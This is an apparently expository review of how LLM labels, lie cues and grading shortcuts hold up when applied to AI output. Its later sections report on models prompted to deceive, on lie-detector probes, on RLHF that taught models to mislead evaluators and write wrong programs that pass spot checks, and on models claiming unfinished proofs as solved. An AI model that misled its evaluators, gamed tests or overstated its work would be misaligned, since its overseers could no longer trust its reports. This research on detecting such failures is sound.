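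| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Types of Wikipedia entry | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Purpose of a citation, detailed prompt | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Purpose of a citation, short prompt | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.767 |

The vote beat at least eight of the eleven models each time. That is a good result for a researcher who has no gold labels and cannot tell which model is best.

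Agreement between models was a less reliable guide to accuracy. The models agreed almost equally well on news topics and film reviews, but the majority vote fell short of a perfect score by more than twice as much on news topics. de-Marcos and colleagues also rated each model by how often it matched the majority, and suggested using the ratings to find outliers. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model against the gold labels but ranked tenth out of eleven for matching the majority, so dropping the two lowest-rated models would have removed the best one. On the citation task, however, it ranked first on both measures.

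Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models and people have trouble with the same texts. They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and themselves as the three human coders. Each coder and model labelled 100 texts per study from the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

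The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders. Researchers can therefore use disagreement among models, as they do disagreement among people, to find texts to review. Clearer instructions helped both people and models. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, however, did worse with the longer instructions.

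Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement and had no gold labels for most texts, so a misreading shared by people and models would look like reliability. Human labels can also contain systematic errors that models avoid. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations where the majority of three people disagreed with the majority of three models. It found that people often chose only one category of harm when several applied, while the models judged each category separately.

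### Dropping uncertain labels

Some researchers keep only the labels a model gives consistently. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) describes running a model five times on each text, keeping labels that appeared in at least four runs and marking the other texts as ambiguous. This removes unstable labels but keeps any mistake the model repeats.

Such a filter can also skew the remaining sample, even if every label it keeps is correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are hostile, and a model labels 90% of the harmless posts with high confidence but only half of the hostile ones, many of which are sarcastic. The filter keeps 630 harmless posts and 150 hostile ones, so the share of hostile posts falls from 30% to 19%.

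There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 900 Reddit comments that had passed a GPT-4o filter with 900 random ones. Another model's confidence was only 0.13 standard deviations higher on the filtered comments. This suggests that the filtered comments were not much easier to label, but it doesn't show whether the filter changed the share of each label.

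Models disagree most on texts that also divide people, so dropping those texts limits a study to the clear cases. On Kohli's MNLI items, keeping only unanimous labels would have discarded 68% of the sample. The remaining mistakes might also lean in one direction. On items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their mistakes were false "contradiction" labels, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the items. Sending uncertain texts to human coders keeps those texts in the study, though someone still has to check a sample of the confident labels.

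### How labelling errors change a study's conclusions

A model's errors matter most when they differ between the groups a study compares. Suppose 30% of posts by supporters of each of two parties are hostile. If a model labels 40% of each party's posts hostile, the comparison still correctly shows no difference. If it misreads one party's slang and labels 40% of that party's posts hostile but 30% of the other's, a researcher with thousands of posts will find a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the same point about regressions, and adds that each model has its own errors, so the choice of model can change the finding.

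Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then used both human and model labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

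GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The researchers weighted the two kinds of case equally and put GPT-4o's overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

More accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. On several tasks, the models' errors distorted the conclusions more than random errors would have at the same F1, which suggests that the errors were related to the groups being compared. A researcher could also exploit the differences between models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one tested combination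 of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

These figures probably overstate how much harm the models themselves do. A result counts as a wrong conclusion even if it falls just below the significance threshold with human labels and just above it with model labels, and error rates near the threshold approached 70%. The study also doesn't show how often a second team of human annotators would have changed the conclusions.

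Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. However, they had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so many of their tasks had perfect agreement, and there was little variation in agreement to compare with the risk. Their result therefore may not conflict with the finding that models and people struggle with the same texts.

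### Subtracting the error found in a random sample

Researchers can correct model labels without assuming anything about how the model errs. They label a random subset by hand, measure the model's average error on it, and subtract that error from the result for the whole collection. Both prediction-powered inference, which *Metric Match* (2026) describes, and design-based supervised learning work this way.

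Suppose a model labels 40% of 10,000 posts as hostile, and a researcher labels 500 random posts by hand. In this subset, the model labels 210 posts as hostile (42%) and the researcher labels 160 (32%). The model's figure is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 40% − 10% = 30%. The hand labels alone would have given 32%, which is higher because the subset happened to contain a slightly larger share of posts that the model labels as hostile.

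The 10,000 model labels add some precision, but less than 10,000 hand labels would. Suppose the model wrongly marked 62 harmless posts in the subset as hostile and missed 12 hostile ones. The corrected estimate would then have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 for the hand labels alone. Matching that precision with hand labels alone would take about 790, so the model saves the researcher about 290 hand labels. If the model mislabeled a quarter of the posts, with errors split equally between the two directions, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the hand labels alone.

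An uncorrected analysis would give a wrong estimate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Adding more model labels would narrow that margin but would not bring the estimate closer to the truth.

Comparing two groups requires more hand labels. If the researcher splits the 500 labels between two parties and the model makes errors at the same rates as before, the corrected analysis will seldom report a false difference, but it will detect a real difference of 5 points only about a third of the time.

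The same trade-off appeared in Baumann and colleagues' tests. When they filled in missing hand labels with model labels and applied no correction, the analysis found a difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed. A correction called confidence-driven inference, which takes more of its hand labels from texts where the model seems likely to be wrong, reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. But the corrections also raised the share of real differences that the analysis missed or reversed, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 hand labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

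*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced design-based supervised learning, reports better results. Across 18 labelling tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The two studies are compatible, because an interval can be reliable but too wide to show a difference.

Researchers can give some texts a higher chance of being hand-labelled than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) collects more human labels from demographic groups whose judgments the model predicts poorly, then weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection. The correction remains unbiased as long as those chances are known and none is zero. A researcher who hand-labels only the texts on which the model was least confident gives the other texts zero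 chance of selection, so the correction misses any errors in the model's confident labels.

The correction also relies on accurate hand labels. If the human coders make a systematic mistake, as they did with the categories of harm, subtracting the model's apparent error brings that mistake into the result. Some texts may not have one right label. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 25% of posts are clearly hostile and another 10% could reasonably go either way, the share of hostile posts lies between 25% and 35%. They use disagreement among models to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, then correct that estimate by having people check a random subset.

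## Deception research: human cues to lying applied to AI text

Checking a random sample by hand shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether the answer a user just received is wrong. People often try to judge whether another person's statement is true from its wording and the speaker's manner, and they do it badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with the 50% that guessing would usually give.

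People recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tend to believe what they hear. But if 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, judges with these rates will catch 47 of them and wrongly reject 351 true statements, so only about 12% of their accusations will be right.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) sets out two possible explanations, that people look for the wrong signs or that liars give few signs away. The many weak cues in *Cues to deception* support the second. Liars were still, on average, less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories had fewer of the small imperfections of ordinary accounts. The signs were clearer when liars badly wanted to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money. Even these differences may be smaller than reported, since *Lessons From Pinocchio* shows how small studies and selective publication can inflate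 published estimates.

Computer programs have done much better on some collections of human text. Science News' *In online reviews, patterns in vocabulary can betray deceit* describes a 2011 study in which Myle Ott and colleagues recruited 400 people to write fake reviews of Chicago hotels and collected 400 real ones from TripAdvisor. Their best program told the fake reviews from the real ones with nearly 90% accuracy, while human readers did little better than chance. But the two sets came from different people writing for different reasons, so the program may have learned differences between recruits and travellers rather than signs of lying.

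Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, removed this difference. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. The usual cues were almost unrelated to deception in these texts, and programs that did well on older collections performed close to chance. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) notes that such programs sometimes beat human judges, but rarely by enough for researchers to give up on human lie detection.

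### Why a lie might show in someone's words

Psychologists have proposed several ways that lying could affect language. Liars may feel guilty or afraid, and their words may reveal some of that. They may distance themselves from the lie by hedging and by saying "I" less often. The effort of inventing a story may lead to shorter sentences and fewer words that draw contrasts, such as "but" and "except". Real memories also contain more detail than invented ones, and the extra detail tends to concern sights, sounds, places and times. Liars also have reason to leave out details that somebody could check.

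These theories have exceptions even among people. Bond and DePaulo point out that everyday lies cause little guilt, and that telling a rehearsed lie can take less effort than telling the truth carefully. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars said "I" less often in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivistic ones. People speaking a second language can also sound deceptive when they are telling the truth, because their accounts are simpler.

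All of these theories describe a speaker who knows the truth and is under some strain when departing from it. A language model writing a hotel review has no stay to remember, so vivid detail takes no extra effort. If a model invents a fact because it never learned the right one, it has no truth to hold back. A model following an instruction to lie is closer to a human liar, since it may have the right answer and have to avoid giving it.

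### Authorship, falsehood and lying

People often confuse three separate questions: whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is false, and whether the model internally represents it as false. Only the last concerns lying. A hallucination is a plausible statement with no factual basis, and a model can produce one without representing it as false. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that these errors were easier to spot in early language models, which often wrote obvious nonsense.

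A cue may help with one of these questions and be useless for the others. A distinctive style can reveal that a machine wrote a train timetable, but not that the times are wrong. Hedging could indicate a falsehood if models hedge more when they are likely to be wrong. Evasion or extra effort could indicate lying, but only if the model has access to the truth.

Models make the same mistake when they are used to detect lies. In Velutharambath and colleagues' tests, language models judged most arguments truthful and often took factual correctness as a sign of honesty. They could therefore miss the deception when a writer argued for a true statement without believing it.

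### Telling AI text from human text

*Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared 1,200 hotel reviews, some written by ChatGPT and the rest by people who were either truthful or deliberately lying. ChatGPT's reviews were more analytic, more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read than the human ones. Across these reviews and a set of 900 news headlines, such features separated AI text from human text 66% to 86% of the time.

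According to the theory about memory, rich description is a sign of truth. A reader who applied that rule to ChatGPT's reviews would tend to believe them, even though they all described stays that never happened. But the comparison can't show which features indicate falsehood, because it included no true accounts by ChatGPT. If the model summarized a hotel's facilities accurately, its style might be much the same.

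People also have mistaken ideas about how machines write. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or a program had written self-descriptions such as dating profiles and Airbnb host introductions. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor giving them immediate feedback helped.

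| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It actually pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | A person | A person |
| Grammatical errors, long words, rare word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions | A person | AI |
| First-person pronouns, family topics | A person | Neither |

Because readers associated the same features with human writing, the researchers could predict which AI texts would fool them. When the researchers selected AI texts with those features, readers judged 66% of them to be human-written, compared with 52% of the texts that people had written.

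The AI texts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are several generations old. Nonsense and repetition were among the few useful signs of AI authorship, and both have probably become rarer as models have improved. The experiments also tested only whether people could tell if a human or an AI wrote a text, such as a dating profile, which is a separate question from whether the text is accurate.

### Cues when a model lies or makes a mistake

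Some human cues to lying do appear when a model plays a liar. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at an Italian science festival in which players questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. One copy had to tell the truth, the other was allowed to lie, and each tried to persuade the player to shut the other off. Players identified the deceptive copy in 235 of 415 games (56.6%).

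The deceptive copy's answers were slightly shorter than the other copy's, averaging 71 words against 75, and more of them contained hedging (30% against 17%). It also responded to the player with questions three times as often. A simple statistical model using these features and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive copy in 75.6% of games held out from training. Choosing the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, more often than the players were.

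Players mostly tested the content of the copies' answers rather than their style. In about two thirds of the games, they put very similar questions to both copies, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. Players who accused a copy directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers may already have made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

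Like human liars, the deceptive copy of GPT-4.1 therefore gave brief, hedged answers in this game, but perhaps for a different reason. Its training text presumably includes many evasive suspects, so it may have imitated their style without lies being any harder for it to generate than true statements. The deceptive copy was also free to tell the truth, but the researchers labelled all its answers as deceptive, so brevity and hedging identify the role it was playing rather than its false statements.

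The 75.6% accuracy also overstates how well these cues would work on a single answer, because the statistical model picked which of two copies was the deceptive one. If both copies give the same number of answers, a hedged answer comes from the deceptive copy only 64% of the time. The training and test games used the same three scenarios and instructions, so the result may depend on how those instructions made GPT-4.1 write.

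There is less evidence about mistakes that models make without being asked to. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) used software that counts words in psychological categories to examine the reasoning models gave when they classified classroom talk. The use of words about insight and causes differed between correct and incorrect classifications. The paper also cites research that linked uncertainty to more hedging and longer answers. Hedging may therefore accompany both lies and mistakes, but lying is associated with shorter answers and uncertainty with longer ones, so a user who looks for mistakes among the shortest answers could miss them.

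Emotion may be another shared cue. *VicSim* (2025) had models play victims answering a dispatcher's questions. It reports that the models expressed more emotion when they made things up, and compares this with human lying. A model with no facts to give about the incident can still fill its answer with distress, so the pattern doesn't require the model to feel the strain of lying.

Very few studies have trained a classifier on human lies and then tested it on a model's falsehoods, so there is no dependable figure for how accurate such a classifier is. The closest evidence is *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), which found that a lie classifier could mistake deceptive statements for truthful ones after a language model reworded them. If the same happens with falsehoods that a model writes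 from scratch, a detector built for human liars will tend to classify too many of them as truthful.

| Judge | What it had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human truths and lies | 54% |
| Trained program | Real and fake human hotel reviews | Nearly 90% |
| Trained programs | Human arguments with and without belief | Near chance |
| People | Human and AI self-descriptions | 50–52% |
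| Trained program | Human and AI reviews or headlines | 66–86% |
| People | Truthful and deceptive copies of GPT-4.1 | 56.6% |
| Trained program | Truthful and deceptive copies of GPT-4.1 | 75.6% |

### Whether lying takes a model more effort

People take longer to answer when they lie. A similar measure for models that reason in writing is the number of tokens they produce before answering, which some companies disclose even when they hide the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) put 210 multiple-choice questions to three models and told each to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a bullshitter, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who speaks without regard for the truth. They expected bullshit to take the least reasoning, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth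 has no need to work it out.

The table gives the typical length of the reasoning as a multiple of the truth-teller's.

| Model | Liar | Bullshitter | Bullshitter's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 | 1.1 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 | 4.0 | 41% |

These figures exclude answers that Gemma gave without reasoning, which made up 28% of its answers as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar. All three models therefore reasoned more when they lied. In some of the written reasoning, the model found the right answer, ruled it out and then chose among the others, which are the steps that psychologists attribute to human liars.

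But the bullshitters reasoned for about as long as the liars, or longer. In that role, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered about three quarters of the questions, yet used twice as many tokens as it did as a truth-teller. Producing falsehoods can't alone explain the extra length. Morales and colleagues suggest that the models may have needed more reasoning to understand an unusual role, or to go against their training to be honest.

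The cue would also be hard to use on a single answer. The experiment compared reasoning on the same question under different instructions, but a user sees only one answer and doesn't know how long honest reasoning about that question would have been. A long count may mean only that the question was hard. Morales and colleagues measured average differences, not how often the count could be used to identify an individual lie. All their models also lied on instruction, whereas a hallucination may involve no extra reasoning.

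### Asking again and reading internal activity

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose some made-up details, such as a name or date that changes from one answer to the next. It misses errors that the model repeats, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study. It also doesn't test for lying, since a model following an instruction to lie could give the same lie every time.

Another approach is to follow a suspicious answer with unrelated yes-or-no questions. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models told to lie answered such questions differently from models told to be truthful, so a simple classifier could tell them apart. They add that it is unclear why the method works, which makes it hard to predict when it will fail.

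Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from that activity whether the model's statement is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B while it played characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. A probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing would give 50%.

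Most of the probes scored between 86% and 94%. However, all the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and all the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction to play a character. When both kinds of answer came after that instruction, one probe fell from 86% to 44% and another from 90% to 33%, though two others barely changed.

A further test checked whether the probes were detecting truth or obedience to instructions. The researchers gave the model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then supplied either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the existing probes scored below 50%, which means they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The program that sorted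 hotel reviews may likewise have learned something that happened to accompany the lies in its training data.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that obedience no longer went with truth. It scored 98% on the characters' answers in both versions of the test. It also passed the test with brackets, as its training had prepared it to do. There may be other confusions that nobody has tested for. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed the obedience test and two similar ones, yet scored only 17% when both kinds of answer followed the character's instruction.

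Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss many errors. The researchers left out questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, because they wanted to detect lies, not mistakes. If a model repeats something false it has learned, a probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly will classify the answer as true.

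## Grading studies: heuristics for marking human work applied to AI answers

A reader who knows the subject can check an answer directly, without relying on signs of lying or access to the model's internal activity. But checking everything takes time, so markers use heuristics. Each of the five below relies on something that is usually true of people.

| Shortcut | Why it works on people |
|---|---|
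| Whoever solves the hard part can do the easy part | People learn simple skills first and build harder ones on them |
| Mistakes cluster by topic | A student who missed a lesson does badly on most questions about it |
| Fluent, detailed prose signals understanding | It is hard to write clearly about something you don't know |
| Shown working deserves credit | The steps on the page are usually the ones that led to the answer |
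| A spot check stands for the rest | Students rarely know which parts the marker will check |

People also reason this way outside the classroom. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You would expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences, even if you had never asked them about it.

### From hard questions to easy ones

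Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one model answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. Because most random pairs led to no revision, they steered the survey towards pairs people saw as related.

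They then trained a small language model to predict people's revisions, and used its predictions to score eight chatbots and other models. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who needs 99% certainty, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392).

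The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. With that weighting, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, which was a little under 40% for both models. People would have been far too confident about all eight. The score also ignores how many questions a model gets wrong, so someone relying on GPT-4 could still have seen far fewer mistakes.

Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked the positions of soccer players in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. In each case, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second right. People may be slow to correct this assumption with experience. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after they had seen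 evidence to the contrary.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the assumption about easy questions on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They used sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data, and ranked the questions by how hard people expected them to be. The models did worse on harder questions, as people do, but still failed some of the easiest. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any subject, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, though it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

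Human checking didn't make up for this. In a second experiment, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct and often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to check against a proposed word.

Both studies predate reasoning models. For newer models, the best comparison comes from South Korea's college entrance exam, because the country's educational broadcaster publishes the share of students who got each question wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested a range of models on 339 of the exam's mathematics questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 answered 93.2% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%. The students' error rates explained only 18% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy, so human difficulty only weakly predicted where the models failed.

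Reasoning sometimes led to wrong answers on the easier questions. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 11 correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. A version of Qwen a quarter the size solved nine of the 23 hardest questions, compared with six for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Gemini 3 Pro got about two of the 339 questions wrong. A marker could safely assume that its answers to the easy questions on this exam were right, but only because it made so few mistakes of any kind. That assumption doesn't extend to other tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%.

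Asking the model which questions are easy is not a reliable substitute. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to problems from a graduate economics exam and found that these details did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy.

### Whether mistakes cluster by topic

Knowing a question's broad subject does little to help a marker find a model's mistakes. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that the discipline and type of question explained little of the variation in leading models' scores. Numerical questions had the lowest average, 82.3%, and non-numerical ones the highest, 87.2%. *BrainBench* (2026) used questions meant to be trivially easy for people. One category contained both questions that all eight models always got right and questions that none of them ever got right.

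Difficulty did cluster within business cases, with a correlation of 0.22 between scores on questions about the same case. If a model got 15% of questions wrong and its mistakes were correlated to the same extent, a mistake on one question about a case would raise the chance of a mistake on another from 15% to about 34%. A marker who finds an error should therefore check the other answers about that case before moving on to the rest of the subject.

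Some AI mistakes fall in topics a teacher could have guessed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models answered nearly all the questions correctly and made their few errors mostly on Bayesian probability and on knowledge that was still changing. As in other studies, different models also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

### Fluent, long and confident answers

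A language model can write a clear explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Across its experiments, 301 people each saw 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

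Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated a random right answer above a random wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token probabilities, which the readers couldn't see, ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, but the difference was not reliable.

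Readers also trusted answers that began "I am sure" much more than those that began "I am not sure", although the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answer was right. But in the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, readers were better calibrated and better at recognizing wrong answers.

Most of these readers knew little about the subjects and had only the explanation to judge by. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, let people check answers online. They asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to investigate.

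Participants answered 74% of the questions correctly in the end, or 73% if they had the suggestions. The model alone was right on 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. A wrong answer about evidence law may contain many true statements on the subject, and confirming those does little to show whether the conclusion is right.

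### Training that rewards convincing answers

Models may also learn to exploit these shortcuts. Post-training often relies on human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and raters tend to reward answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people could judge the output of two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

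| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made people approve of more answers but hardly made the answers more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they hadn't become careless.

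Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model would therefore more often have misled a marker who treated coherence as a sign of understanding.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked quickly, so the effect may differ in size for experts or current chatbots. However, the reward probably caused the effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

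### What a spot check can miss

The programming experiment shows how training can make a spot check unreliable. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests.

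A student who knew the examiner would check only the first two lines might do something similar, but training can fit a model to a marker's habits over thousands of attempts without anyone intending it.

A check can also miss failures that occur only on some runs. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each as tools for medical assessment. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one other. A tool that fails one run in three has a two-in-three chance of passing a single-run check.

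Random sampling avoids the problem of predictable checks, provided the marker samples from the answers people will use and can recognize a wrong one. It still takes more checking than many markers expect. If 30 random answers contain no mistakes, the error rate in a large batch could still be almost 10%, because a batch with that many errors would produce a clean sample about once in 20 tries. This calculation is the same for students and models.

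### Credit for shown working

Marks for working reward a student who understands the method but makes a slip. They make sense only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the model's answer before asking for an explanation, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer, even though it looked like working.

Reasoning models write their working before they answer, so the working can affect the result. A marker still has to be careful about what to infer from it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reasoned for longer, the length of their reasoning tracked a problem's difficulty for people more closely than the model's own chance of failing. Long working may therefore come from a problem that people find hard but that the model has quite likely solved.

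Mathematical proofs are a stricter test because the reasoning is itself the answer. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark eleven models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts marked each problem out of seven. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

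The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 admitted it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded, so a marker can take some guidance from how they present their work, but the models' presentation gave no such guidance. The most common faults in the proofs were logical errors. Models also dismissed essential steps as "trivial" or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold.

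Sometimes the working did deserve credit. In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of a problem, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards one clearly marked final answer. A marker who looked only at the last line would have missed the correct result.

Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as markers and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average scores out of 42.

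| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | o3-mini | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 21.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 18.8 |

QwQ got its highest score from o3-mini, perhaps because QwQ's solutions were simpler and easier to follow. If so, o3-mini was biased towards clear presentation, as human markers are. Overall, o4-mini's marks were closest to the experts', but it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

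### Rubrics, practice and honest claims

More detailed marking schemes leave less room for such impressions. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had models study reference solutions, derive a rubric for each problem and then mark in several steps. The resulting marks agreed more closely with human ones and were more consistent about partial credit. Under the strict rubric reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a proof with unjustified claims can't receive six points out of seven, and partial progress earns a point only if the guidelines list it, so plausible working earns nothing by itself.

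*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic marker for olympiad proofs and described its marks as a reasonable proxy, but relied on human experts for its main results.

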